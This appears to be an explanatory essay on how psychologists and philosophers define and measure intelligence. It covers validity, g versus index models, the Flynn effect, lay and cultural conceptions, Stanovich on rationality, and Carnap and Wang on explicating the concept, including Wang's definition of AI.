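*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a simpler account. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Correlation is not enough. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary but does not measure it, because learning words does not make feet grow. On this account, a test could be valid without good evidence that it is, or invalid despite a great deal of supporting evidence.

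*What is Scientific Definition?* (Hibberd, 2019) similarly argues that a definition should describe a thing's essential features. Water, for example, is a substance in which an oxygen atom binds with two hydrogen atoms. An operational definition gives instructions for detecting something, and we should not confuse the signs of water with water. Hibberd adds that if repeated attempts to define a concept by its essential features fail, the everyday word may not refer to any real kind of thing. That could be true of "intelligence", and if it is, the causal account implies that no test can validly measure it.

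### Common causes and indexes

Borsboom also co-wrote the strongest modern defence of Boring's definition. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) compares two ways of getting a single number from the correlations in the positive manifold.

In a common-cause model, which psychologists call "reflective", g exists independently of the tests and causes the scores. Thermometers are the usual example. Their readings rise and fall together because the temperature affects them all. Any one of them can be replaced, and adding another would improve the estimate, but it would still be an estimate of temperature.

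In an index model, which psychologists call "formative", the number summarizes the scores and does not cause them. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, for example, combines the share prices of 30 large American companies, but a rise in the average does not push up those prices. Replacing one company with another changes what the number summarizes, even if the old and new versions usually move together.

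This difference affects how a test can be wrong. A test meant to measure a common cause is wrong if something else produces the scores. An index can be miscalculated or badly chosen for its purpose, but it can't mismeasure a hidden quantity, because it isn't meant to measure one.

### Abilities that strengthen one another

An index doesn't explain the correlations. One explanation is Godfrey Thomson's 1916 sampling theory, in which tests correlate because they draw on overlapping mental processes, as in the earlier example of abilities A, B and C. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom prefer the mutualism model, in which abilities help one another to grow. For example, a large vocabulary helps a child follow more explanations and so learn to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child work out the meanings of more new words.

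van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give the model's equation, which comes from the study of ecosystems where species benefit each other:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of one ability and $a_i$ is how fast it grows. $K_i$ is the limit it would reach without help from other abilities, and depends on genes and environment. $M_{ij}$ is how strongly ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when

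$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

So each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. Suppose that there are three abilities, vocabulary, number series and shape puzzles, and that every M is 0.2. Solving the three equations gives, for vocabulary,

$$x_1 = \tfrac{5}{18}\,(4K_1 + K_2 + K_3)$$

and the other two follow the same pattern. Suppose also that the three limits vary equally from person to person and have nothing to do with one another, so that a high limit in one says nothing about the rest. Vocabulary and number series still correlate. Their shared variation is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, the variation in each is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, and 9/18 is 0.5.

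This gives the same table of correlations as the example in the previous section. A common cause can also produce it if each test correlates with g at about .71, since .71 × .71 is about 0.5. Van der Maas and colleagues make the general point that when all the interactions are equal, a mutualism model implies the same pattern of correlations as a model with one common factor. Factor analysis of that pattern therefore can't show which model is right.

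A teaching experiment could help. If better teaching raises a child's limit for vocabulary by 9 points, the equations give a rise of 10 points in vocabulary and 2.5 in each of the other abilities. If g is the only link between the abilities, teaching words should improve only vocabulary. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* cites evidence that vocabulary growth improves performance on matrix puzzles, and vice versa. But such effects are often weak and limited to related abilities. The model allows for weak effects, and even a few harmful ones, but finding effects between abilities would not rule out a common cause as well.

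If mutualism is right, there is no single correct set of subtests. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom say the choice is pragmatic and depends mainly on how well the test predicts success in school, work or society. If a society comes to value computational thinking more, testers may add it. Van der Maas and his colleagues even suggest that an index might include the number of books a person owns, because books are part of the environment in which abilities strengthen one another.

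Parental income predicts success at school, but few people would count it as part of a child's intelligence. If we chose measurements only by how well they predict that success, it would be hard to keep income out. We need some broader idea of intelligence to decide which measurements are candidates for an index of intelligence before we compare how well they predict.

The defence of Boring is also conditional. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom reach his conclusion by supposing that there is no common factor, whereas Boring accepted Spearman's. On the causal account of validity, tests cannot measure a common cause that does not exist. Van der Maas and his colleagues also doubt that "measurement" is the right word for computing an index, and they accept that intelligence is what IQ tests measure only if people insist on keeping the word "measure".

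### The case for g as a cause

Those who believe in a causal g object to the alternatives. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck argued against sampling theory that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, even though such tests should involve few mental processes. Gilles Gignac argued that if mutualism were correct, correlations among abilities would be weak in small children and grow as the abilities interact, but that g is already stable from age three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong.

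*The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (2025) examined the genetic influences on twelve tests. On average, one common genetic factor accounted for about 47 percent of the genetic variation in a test, and the other 53 percent was specific to that test. Every test was related to the common factor, reaction time only weakly (.26) and a test of verbal and numerical reasoning very strongly (.92).

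We would expect this much genetic overlap if g were a biological cause, but we would also expect it from mutualism. In the example with three abilities, a gene that directly raised only the limit for vocabulary would end up raising all three scores, so a geneticist would find that the tests had genes in common. We could better distinguish the two explanations by comparing the size of each gene's effects. The vocabulary gene would affect vocabulary four times as much as either of the other two abilities, while a gene that worked through g would affect all three equally.

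In *More than “just 1 g”?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) propose that there are two kinds of g. They suggest that one is a cause of performance on tests of fluid abilities, such as solving unfamiliar problems, and that the other is only an index, which arises from tests of crystallized abilities, which use existing knowledge. They want to explain why the fluid group is almost indistinguishable from g when psychologists group the tests, even though the individual tests most closely related to g are usually those of vocabulary and knowledge. They support their proposal with an analysis of how the tests in each group connect, and with four genetic datasets.

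Their proposal is new and needs testing by people who don't already favour a causal g. They also concede a good deal to the other side, since much of an IQ test's content would then belong to an index. Van der Maas and colleagues, who support mutualism, similarly concede that a central process, overlap between tests and mutual strengthening may all contribute. Their main complaint about g is that after a century its supporters still do not agree on what it is.

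### Did people become more intelligent?

IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it. According to *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, the worldwide gain from 1909 to 2013 was about 30 points, with 35 for fluid abilities and 25 for crystallized ones. Thirty points is two standard deviations, so by 2013 standards the average person of 1909 would score about 70, lower than roughly 98 percent of people. It is hard to believe that a population that ran railways, courts and hospitals was so lacking in intelligence in the ordinary sense.

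Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, examined the rise in scores among 1,187 twins from around Louisville, Kentucky, who took the Wechsler children's intelligence tests between 1957 and 1999. Children born a decade later scored about 3 points higher on the same edition. But the publisher reset the average to 100 with each new edition, so children of the same age and generation scored lower on the new edition than on the old.

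Under the strict view, whether people became more intelligent depends on which score defines intelligence. Average scores on the same edition of a test rose, but average IQ did not, because IQ is a person's standing among people of the same age and time, and its average is always 100. Both definitions specify a procedure, and the strict view provides no reason to prefer either.

Comparing editions is also a problem for the operational definition. Bridgman would let two procedures share a name if they agreed wherever both applied, and these editions do not agree. A simple conversion, like the one between feet and metres, would fix this if every new edition lowered scores by the same number of points, but the drop per edition ranged from about 3 points, for verbal scores at age 15, to nearly 7, for non-verbal scores at age 9. On Bridgman's strict terms, each edition measures a different intelligence,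 and no edition was in use long enough for scores on it to rise by 30 points.

Someone who believes that g is a cause has to ask whether g rose. If only g had risen, the gains should have been largest on the tests most closely related to g. Giangrande and colleagues found that eight of the eleven subtests broke this pattern. Non-verbal tests gained more than expected, and several verbal tests gained less. Coding scores rose by about 5 IQ points a decade, while vocabulary scores did not rise significantly. Some researchers call such gains "hollow", because people improved at particular tests without becoming more intelligent in general.

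Giangrande and colleagues reply that g is a statistical construct, not intelligence itself. They add that iodine deficiency and prenatal alcohol exposure harm mental abilities in ways that don't follow g exactly, yet nobody calls that harm hollow. This is a good argument that the gains matter, but it doesn't show that g rose. Their single-factor model estimates that general ability rose about 3 points a decade, but it fitted the data poorly. Someone who thinks g is a cause of test performance can reasonably say that part of the rise was in g and part was in narrower skills. In that case, an IQ test could rank people within a generation well and still be wrong about the difference between generations.

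On the index view, the index rose, and the useful question is which abilities rose and why. Mutualism predicts uneven gains. In the example with three abilities, all three tests are equally related to g, but raising everyone's limit for vocabulary by 9 points raises vocabulary scores by 10 points and the other two scores by 2.5 each. The correlations don't change, because each test's scores rise by the same amount for everyone.

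Data from Austria are consistent with this. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, compared 1,392 people who took an intelligence test at three dates between 2005 and 2018. Scores rose on every part of the test, by the equivalent of 3 to 14 IQ points. The study's measure of how strongly the parts correlate fell only from .908 to .892, a drop that could be due to chance. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports similar results for 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers. Stable correlations do not show that g stayed the same or that it rose.

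More recently, gains have slowed in some countries and reversed in others, including Norway and Denmark. In Germany, students' fluid abilities declined between 2012 and 2022. *No Age of Inattention* (Pietschnig, 2026) compared Austrian adults tested in the early 2000s with similar adults tested in 2025. Selective attention improved by 0.12 standard deviations, the ability to manage interference hardly changed, and sustained attention may have fallen by 0.27. An equally weighted index of the three would show a slight decline, but leaving out sustained attention would change that to a slight improvement.

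Test scores can fall without a decline in ability. In 2015 researchers reported that scores in France on the Wechsler test for adults had fallen between 1999 and 2009. According to Andrzejewski and colleagues, a later analysis traced the fall to the questions, some of which had become harder for people of the same ability. A question can become harder if, for example, it asks about someone who was once famous but whom most people have since forgotten. If the test defined intelligence, the lower scores would still mean that the French had become less intelligent. Hardly any psychologist would accept that conclusion, and researchers who compare generations now routinely check for such changes in the questions.

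Cronbach and Meehl suggested a further check for the effects of coaching. If coaching improves both a pupil's test score and the pupil's thinking at school, the test is measuring something real. If only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of that pupil's intellect. We can apply the same check to a century of schooling, better nutrition and familiarity with puzzles. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* repeats a warning that younger generations do better on similar tests but are not necessarily "smarter" in practice. To find out, researchers would have to decide what else should have improved if people had become more intelligent, then look for it outside the tests.

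## What does the everyday word cover that the tests leave out?

In a study published in 1981, Robert Sternberg, then a psychologist at Yale, and three colleagues asked people what they meant by intelligence. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980) describes how the researchers asked people in a college library, at a supermarket and in a railway station to list behaviours typical of "intelligence", "academic intelligence", "everyday intelligence" or "unintelligence". Experts on intelligence and laypeople who were not students then rated the behaviours, for example by how typical each was of an ideally intelligent person.

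*Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (Sternberg, 1985) summarizes the results of a factor analysis that sorted the laypeople's ratings into three groups. Practical problem-solving included reasoning logically and seeing all sides of a problem. Verbal ability included speaking clearly and conversing well. Social competence included accepting others for what they are, admitting mistakes and taking an interest in the world. IQ tests contain plenty of reasoning and vocabulary, but they don't test social behaviours such as admitting mistakes.

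The experts' ratings produced similar factors, and the agreement surprised Sternberg. But the two groups differed over knowledge. According to *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory* (Coane, Cipollini and colleagues, 2023), laypeople in the 1981 study grouped being knowledgeable about a field with verbal ability. For the experts, stored knowledge was not a clear dimension, and they associated problem-solving with applying knowledge to the problem at hand. Creativity was also more prominent in the experts' ratings.

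The laypeople also rated themselves and took an IQ test. Those whose self-ratings came closer to the ideal tended to have higher scores, so the everyday idea and the tests overlap a good deal. But some parts of the everyday idea may still be unrelated to IQ. People who reason well may have rated themselves as good reasoners, and that alone could produce the correlation even if admitting mistakes had nothing to do with test scores.

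More recently, Coane and colleagues asked 402 young American adults, "What does 'being intelligent' mean to you?" Of these, 49 percent mentioned knowledge, 30 percent mentioned several kinds or components of intelligence, and 29 percent mentioned mastery, such as a deep understanding of a subject. Only 6 percent mentioned creativity. Coane and colleagues call the typical view "Knowledge Plus", meaning that an intelligent person has knowledge and uses it to solve problems and learn more.

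These percentages are lower limits, because people who type a sentence or two into an online survey leave out things they would agree with if asked. The 1981 study gave people a list to rate, which is probably why it found more. Still, the emphasis on knowledge matters to researchers who ask people to estimate their own intelligence. Someone who reads a lot may rate themselves highly for that reason, while the researcher wanted to know how well they solve unfamiliar puzzles.

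### Herbal medicine and English vocabulary

Ideas of intelligence also vary with what people count as success. Curry (2021) gives examples in *Street Smarts*, a philosopher's defence of the everyday concept. The Chewa of Zambia associate intelligence with obedience and cooperation, which help the community as well as the individual. The Luo of Kenya have separate terms for intelligence based on knowledge, respect, practice and initiative. In the United States, one study found that white and Asian parents who stressed school achievement thought of intelligence mainly as analytical ability, while Latino parents who stressed getting on with people thought of it mainly as social competence. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, add that some cultures do not share the Western emphasis on mental speed, which is part of intelligence in Boring's sense.

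Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko studied one of these differences in Usenge, a village in Kenya where more than 95 percent of the children had parasitic illnesses. *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* (2021) explains that these illnesses kept people from school and work, and could kill them. Families could not have afforded Western medicines, so children treated themselves with herbs that their community had found to work. The researchers wrote a test of whether a child could recognize an illness and choose a remedy, and also gave the children conventional tests.

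According to Curry, the children's skill with remedies was uncorrelated with their scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Children with larger English vocabularies, which the researchers used as a measure of crystallized intelligence, tended to know less about herbs. The children spoke English at school, but many families in the village did not value Western schooling highly, and some people refused to take bookish children as apprentices.

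The negative correlation is weak evidence that practical intelligence is separate from the academic kind, or opposed to it, because how children divide their time could explain it. Suppose two children learn equally fast, but one spends 30 hours a week at school and 10 with a healer, while the other does the reverse. The first will learn about three times as many English words, and the second about three times as many remedies. In a village full of such children, the two tests would correlate negatively even though everyone learned equally fast. The lack of correlation with fluid intelligence is better evidence, since schooling should affect fluid intelligence less, but large differences in how much children have been taught about herbs could also hide a connection.

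The study better supports the more modest claim that someone using an English vocabulary test to find the village's most capable children would have passed over many of those best at keeping people healthy.

*Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* (2020), a review of research in Africa, recommends changing the tests so that their items look more like real life. It cites the observation that students who fail abstract mathematics problems at school can do complicated calculations when they trade in the street. Supporters of a narrow definition could accept this advice, because a school test that misses arithmetic students can do while trading is a poor test of arithmetic, however intelligence is defined.

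Curry proposes a definition that fits all these cultures. By this definition, being intelligent means being comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that the person judging considers worth solving. A teacher can then call a child bright while a healer calls the same child dull, and both can be right. Curry also applies the definition to the rise in IQ scores. You probably have a higher IQ than your grandparents, but they trained their minds for different problems, so it doesn't follow that you are smarter overall.

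This definition makes sense of how people talk. But if the teacher and the healer disagree only about which problems matter, testing the child further will not settle their disagreement. A psychologist using this definition also has no common scale for comparing the children of Usenge with children in Paris.

### The case for broad definitions

Supporters of a broad scientific definition can point out that the people who made the tests had one. Binet put judgement and adapting to circumstances at the centre of intelligence. Sternberg (2022), in *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence*, writes that David Wechsler, who created the most widely known tests after Binet's, held a very similar view. Sternberg and Kaufman report that experts at symposia in 1921 and 1986 stressed the ability to learn and to adapt to the environment. Supporters of broad definitions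 can therefore argue that they are asking psychologists to measure what psychologists have long said they were interested in.

The best-known broad theory is Howard Gardner's, which divides intelligence into eight kinds: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, naturalist, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Gardner regards them as fairly independent of one another. His theory treats dancing well as a sign of intelligence, not merely talent, even in someone who struggles with algebra.

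Sternberg's theory divides intelligence by what people do with it. He recalls in *The Theory of Successful Intelligence* that the theory began in 1980 as an account of analytical thinking and added creative and practical aspects in 1984. People use practical intelligence to adapt to their surroundings, change them, or find better ones. It depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience and often cannot put into words. Knowing when a manager will agree to a request is one example. *Reframing Social and Emotional Development of the Gifted* (2024) reports that tacit knowledge predicts success among business managers, salespeople, military officers and professors. It also says that in a study by Grigorenko and Sternberg, practical intelligence predicted physical and mental health better than academic intelligence did.

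*The Intelligent Attitude* (Sternberg, 2022) lists ways in which practical problems differ from test items. Practical problems often have no single correct answer, and may have no satisfactory one. They change while people work on them, usually in groups and without all the information they need. The stakes can be high and the emotions strong. A couple deciding whether to move an elderly parent into their home faces most of these difficulties at once. Gignac and Szodorai's operational definition leaves such problems out.

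Sternberg now argues that intelligence includes attitudes too. People may be able to judge evidence well but not care whether their beliefs are true. Sternberg thinks the most important attitudes are wanting relevant information, handling it honestly, and using it for good ends. Using information to make the world better on balance for everyone is part of what Sternberg calls "adaptive intelligence". Sternberg's preliminary questionnaire for measuring these attitudes asks, for example, whether people try to look at problems in their lives from many points of view. Validation of the questionnaire has only begun, and anyone can give the answer that sounds better.

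Sternberg's adaptive intelligence requires using information for everyone's good, so deceiving auditors for years does not count, however much planning the fraud took. Most people would still call the fraudster intelligent. Sternberg can agree by separating ability from attitude, but then he needs a name for the ability alone.

The main practical argument for broad definitions is that if people equate test scores with intelligence, schools will train the skills that raise scores, and other abilities will seem less valuable. American universities have long used admissions tests such as the SAT, which correlate with intelligence tests about as highly as intelligence tests correlate with one another. An article from the AFT, an American teachers' union, objects that many educational practices fit the view of IQ as fixed and decisive, and proposes treating abilities as expertise that children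 are still developing.

Curry's examples support part of this. American parents enrol promising children in SAT classes, while parents in Usenge encourage theirs to leave school and become apprentices. Adults in both places cultivate the kind of intelligence they recognize, and the next generation gets more of it. But a new definition would not be enough to change what a university selects for. An admissions office with 40,000 applications uses the SAT partly because it provides a score for each applicant, and calling tacit knowledge a form of intelligence would not give the office a score for that.

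Teachers have a better reason to keep the everyday concept. They see pupils over months, in discussions and group work as well as examinations, and they have to tell parents and other teachers what they have noticed. Curry points out that we call people intelligent to explain what they did, to judge it, and to encourage more of it, as well as to predict what they will do. A teacher who tells a quiet pupil, "That was an intelligent question", is describing the question and encouraging the pupil to ask another. If the school allowed the word only for test scores, the teacher would need another word for the same purpose.

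Terman found mistakes in teachers' judgements of intelligence, so the everyday concept needs some care in the classroom. But a teacher can check an impression against a test score without giving up the word.

### Stanovich's case for separate names

Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, agrees with the critics that IQ tests leave out important kinds of thinking. But in a 2014 essay in the Journal of Intelligence, he argued that psychologists should keep "intelligence" for the abilities the tests measure and give the other kinds their own names and, where possible, their own tests. English already has words for some of these, such as "rationality", "wisdom" and "creativity".

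Stanovich's main example is rationality, which means choosing actions that suit one's goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. Psychologists have many tasks that measure both. Some test whether people change their choice when the same options are described differently, and others test whether people ignore how common something is when they estimate its probability. Common IQ tests include no such tasks, but many definitions of intelligence mention adaptive decision-making, which leads people to think the tests cover it.

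Stanovich accuses broad theorists of inflating the word "intelligence." Stanovich argues that saying someone has high bodily-kinesthetic intelligence means little more than that they use their body very well, and that the talent is called "intelligence" to give it some prestige. That prestige is also why teachers like the idea, since it lets them tell pupils that "everyone is intelligent in some way."

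Stanovich argues that this strategy backfires. After a century of testing, people associate the word "intelligence" with IQ more than with anything else. If theorists also apply the word to music, dance and friendship, it covers even more of what people admire, and IQ gains prestige by association, although Gardner and Sternberg wanted to reduce that prestige. Using one word for all these abilities also suggests that they go together, which is the opposite of what Gardner believes.

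Stanovich did not test this prediction. The opposite is also plausible, since a school that celebrates eight intelligences may pay less attention to the two or three on an IQ test. Coane and colleagues found that many young Americans mentioned different types of intelligence without prompting, and Gardner's theory is well known in American schools. That suggests the theory has influenced how people use the word "intelligence", but we would also have to ask how much people respect a high IQ to know whether Stanovich is right.

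Ordinary speakers already draw some of the distinctions Stanovich wants. In 1985 Sternberg asked 285 professors of art, business, philosophy and physics, and 30 laypeople, to rate long lists of behaviours by how typical they were of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. In every group except the philosophers, intelligence was closer to wisdom than either was to creativity. Among the business professors, behaviours that seemed more creative tended to seem less wise. People do not use the three words interchangeably, but their ideas of intelligence and wisdom overlap. The laypeople of 1981 also counted social competence as part of intelligence, so the everyday word was already broader than IQ, and confining it to test scores would change its ordinary meaning.

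### Can intelligent people be foolish?

Stanovich is especially interested in intelligent people who act foolishly. His 2018 article, *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*, gives examples of serious mistakes, including prosecutors pursuing innocent people because they settled on a theory too early. Most people find it puzzling that someone bright could do this. It isn't puzzling if "intelligent" means good at the kind of problems on an IQ test, because the tests don't measure how well a prosecutor weighs evidence. But if the word means good at making decisions, then "an intelligent person who makes bad decisions" is a contradiction.

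This objection is decisive only against the broadest definitions. Someone who usually decides well can still make one terrible decision, just as a good driver can have an accident. A person who scores high on tests but makes bad decisions for decades is a harder case. Under a definition based on success at reaching goals, like Legg and Hutter's, those decisions count against the person's intelligence, though success elsewhere can still count in its favor. Sternberg argues instead that such a person has the ability but lacks the attitude.

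Sternberg and Stanovich would therefore both say that the prosecutor can reason well but did not do so here. Stanovich would call this a failure of rationality, while Sternberg would call it a failure of the attitudes he counts as part of intelligence. Stanovich's wording is clearer to someone who has read neither, because it doesn't require explaining that an intelligent person lacked part of intelligence.

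Stanovich says clever people's foolishness surprises us because we assume that intelligence and rationality go together. We might assume this without thinking they are the same thing, just as we are surprised when a rich person lives in a tiny flat. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how well test scores predict rational thinking.

### Do people with high scores think more rationally?

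"Dysrationalia" is a name for thinking irrationally despite having adequate intelligence. *"Dysrationalia" Among University Students* (2019) uses a well-known problem to separate the capacity for careful thought from the tendency to engage in it. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people say ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is five cents. The arithmetic is easy for most adults, so the problem mainly tests whether they check their first thought.

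The bat and ball question belongs to a three-question test of cognitive reflection. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (2013) cites work by Maggie Toplak and others in which this test predicted rational answers on reasoning tasks better than cognitive ability did. Because the questions require mathematics, the test may itself partly measure intelligence. The 2013 study tried to limit this problem by counting only the tempting wrong answers, not ordinary slips in arithmetic.

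Researchers disagree about how strongly intelligence and rationality are connected. Stankov (2017), in *Overemphasized “g”*, describes the correlation between intelligence and measures of cognitive bias as low, and repeats the argument that people with high IQs are about as likely to fall for these biases as people with low ones. Stanovich's own summary in 2014 was less dramatic, saying that most of the rational thinking abilities did correlate with the other mental tests and only some were separate or nearly so. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, likewise say that intelligence is only one of the things that help people do well on these tasks.

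Another is actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider other opinions and evidence against one's own. Stanovich and Toplak measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "A person should always consider new possibilities". People who score high do better on many tasks designed to expose biases, often even after researchers allow for differences in cognitive ability. They are also less superstitious, with a correlation of −.44 in a university sample, so open-mindedness accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in superstitious thinking. The correlations with belief in conspiracy theories were weaker, at −.34 and −.26 in Stanovich and Toplak's university samples and only −.07 in another group's study.

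The most striking exception is myside bias, the habit of judging evidence more favorably when it supports what one already believes. Open-mindedness scores do not predict who avoids it, even though an open-minded person should be less prone to it almost by definition. Stanovich also says that myside bias may be the kind of irrationality least related to general intelligence. A very intelligent person who sincerely values open-mindedness can still be unfair to the other side in a political argument, and neither test would predict it.

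These findings support Stanovich's view that "intelligent" and "rational" should not mean the same thing, but they don't yet show that rationality is a single trait. Stankov requires, among other things, that measures of rationality be reliable and correlate well enough with one another. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, call for a "rationality quotient" to go with IQ, and Stanovich and co-workers have since built a test to provide one. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (2023) reports that this test has 20 subtests, takes about three hours and gives a single overall score. The article also presents tasks that researchers can use separately, which makes more sense for anyone who doubts that a single score means much.

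A new name doesn't guarantee a good measure either. Several researchers had reported correlations of about −.6 or −.7 between open-mindedness and religious belief, which would make devout people look very closed-minded. Stanovich and Toplak traced much of this to questions about whether people should revise their "beliefs" in light of new evidence. The word may make a religious person think of God and a secular person think of a favourite soft drink. When other researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion" in one version of the questions, the correlation weakened from −.42 to −.20. Stanovich and Toplak had written such questions themselves, and they admit they would have noticed the problem sooner if the results had made secular people look bad.

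### Are the other intelligences separate from g?

Gardner's belief that the intelligences are fairly independent conflicts with the positive manifold. If musical and spatial ability also correlate with reasoning, Gardner is wrong about their independence, although the abilities might still be worth naming. Sternberg says that neither he nor Gardner has produced standardized tests of the skills in their theories. Coane and colleagues add that it remains unclear how to measure each of Gardner's intelligences adequately, and some critics call them talents.

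The evidence on practical intelligence is mixed. Coane and colleagues cite work in which it appears independent of both fluid and crystallized intelligence. They also cite a study of American adults in which tacit knowledge of everyday matters, such as student life and entry-level jobs, had a moderate to high correlation with g. The overlap was larger for measures of ordinary situations than for measures of specialized ones. Experience could explain this difference. Most people have had a chance to learn how to deal with a difficult housemate, so those who learn quickly will know more about it, but knowing how to command a platoon depends more on having had the chance to learn, which test scores don't measure.

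Psychologists measure emotional intelligence both with tasks, such as recognizing an expression, and with questionnaires about how well people think they handle emotions. Sternberg reports that the two kinds of measure correlate little or not at all, and concludes that they measure different things and that both can be useful. Both conclusions may be true, but the first is a good reason not to call both results "emotional intelligence".

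A low correlation with g does not by itself make something a kind of intelligence. Shoe size among adults has little to do with reasoning, and nobody considers it a form of intelligence. A separate name can still be useful when the correlation is high. Height and weight go together, for example, and doctors record both. A teacher can praise a pupil's musical intelligence without having measured anything, but anyone who says it is independent of the pupil's IQ is making a claim about correlations and needs a test of musical ability to support it.

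## How can one definition be better than another if neither is true?

Stanovich and Sternberg would describe a clever prosecutor's mistake in different words, but neither would be getting a fact wrong. Rudolf Carnap found a similar dispute over the word "probability". In a passage Chen quotes from *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap wrote that when the original concept is vague, we can ask only whether a new definition of it is satisfactory and whether another would be more so. He thought it made no good sense to ask whether the definition is right or wrong.

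Carnap called this kind of replacement explication, and A General Theory of Intelligence reproduces his four requirements for it. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, though Carnap allowed considerable differences. The rules for using it should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning useful for stating many general laws. And it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow. Carnap considered simplicity the least important requirement and used it mainly to choose between concepts that seemed equally fruitful.

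One of his examples was "fish". People once used the word for almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes both. Whales have lungs and warm blood and suckle their young, so apart from living in the sea, they have little in common with herring that horses don't also have. The narrower concept departs from the old use, but zoologists can say much more that applies to everything it covers.

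Carnap also noticed that people who argued about the definition of probability often had two different concepts in mind. One is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, as when a detective says that the butler probably did it. The other is how often something happens in the long run, as when a gambler says that a die has one chance in six of landing on four. A definition of the gambler's concept can be good even though it doesn't help the detective, who is investigating a single murder and has no long run to count. Disputes about intelligence can go wrong in the same way. A psychologist who wants to know why some children learn to read sooner than others may be trying to replace a different concept than an engineer who wants to build a machine that can cope with new problems.

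Carnap wanted more from a definition than exactness. He described psychologists who had defined quantities by describing tests exactly, hoped to find laws connecting them with other quantities, found none, and dropped them. IQ has done better, because it correlates with school grades and, less strongly, with performance at work. These correlations are not laws like those of physics, but the abandoned quantities lacked connections of this kind.

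### Wang's definition

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applies the four requirements to intelligence. Similarity rules out any definition that an average human would fail to meet. It also rules out definitions that only humans could meet, since people already talk sensibly about intelligent animals. Finally, it rules out definitions so broad that a list-sorting program would qualify. Exactness rules out defining intelligence in terms of "mind", "thinking" or "wisdom", which are just as vague. Wang values simplicity because simple concepts are easier to use.

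Carnap and Wang mean different things by fruitfulness, and a definition could be fruitful in one sense but not the other. Carnap wanted concepts that help scientists state laws. Wang wants a definition that guides people building something, for example by separating the features of the human mind that a machine needs from those it doesn't.

Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when the system does not know a procedure that would solve its problem perfectly, and resources are insufficient when it knows one but has no time to carry it out. Wang adds that the system must have limited capacity and that new tasks, which need an answer in time, may arrive at any moment and be about anything. A traveller whose train is cancelled in a strange city,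 for example, has no complete list of routes and no time to compare them all.

Wang defines adaptation as a single system using its past experience to deal with the future. Evolutionary changes in a species do not count, and adaptation does not have to succeed. If the traveller chooses a bus company that has always been reliable and the bus breaks down, the choice was still adaptive because past experience supported it.

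On this definition, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which we call instinct in animals and computation in machines. A pocket calculator has no intelligence, however many sums it gets right. In Wang's view, intelligence is most useful where conditions change with some pattern. A fixed ability is simpler and more efficient where conditions hardly change, and neither helps where they change without any pattern.

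Wang used the definition to design a program called NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which divides its limited time among many tasks and revises its beliefs as evidence arrives. Chen cites a 2018 survey in which 56 percent of respondents, who included researchers and AI engineers, agreed with the definition, more than agreed with any of the other eight. The result is good evidence that the definition is similar to what specialists mean by "intelligence", but little evidence that it is fruitful.

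### Five goals called AI

Wang argues that AI researchers have been pursuing five different goals under one name, each of which is to copy a different aspect of the human mind. To compare them, he describes a person or a computer as a series of inputs, internal states and actions, and asks which of these the computer must share with the person. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) adds the kind of test that each goal implies.

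| Kind of AI | What the computer must share with a person | How researchers would judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and actions | Likeness to the human brain |
| Behaviour | Inputs and actions | Whether people can tell it from a human in conversation |
| Capability | Solutions to some hard problems | Scores on those problems |
| Function | Ways of turning a problem into a solution, such as planning or learning | A list of functions to check |
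| Principle | A general rule connecting all its experience with all its actions | Agreement with that rule |

Achieving one of these goals does not necessarily achieve the others. Wang argues that even a perfect copy of the brain might not meet the other four, because human behaviour also depends on a human body and a human life. A simulated brain that had never been hungry or had a mother would probably not talk like someone who had. Similarly, flying and flying like a bird are both reasonable aims for an engineer, but one who confuses them will reject good aeroplane designs because the wings don't flap.

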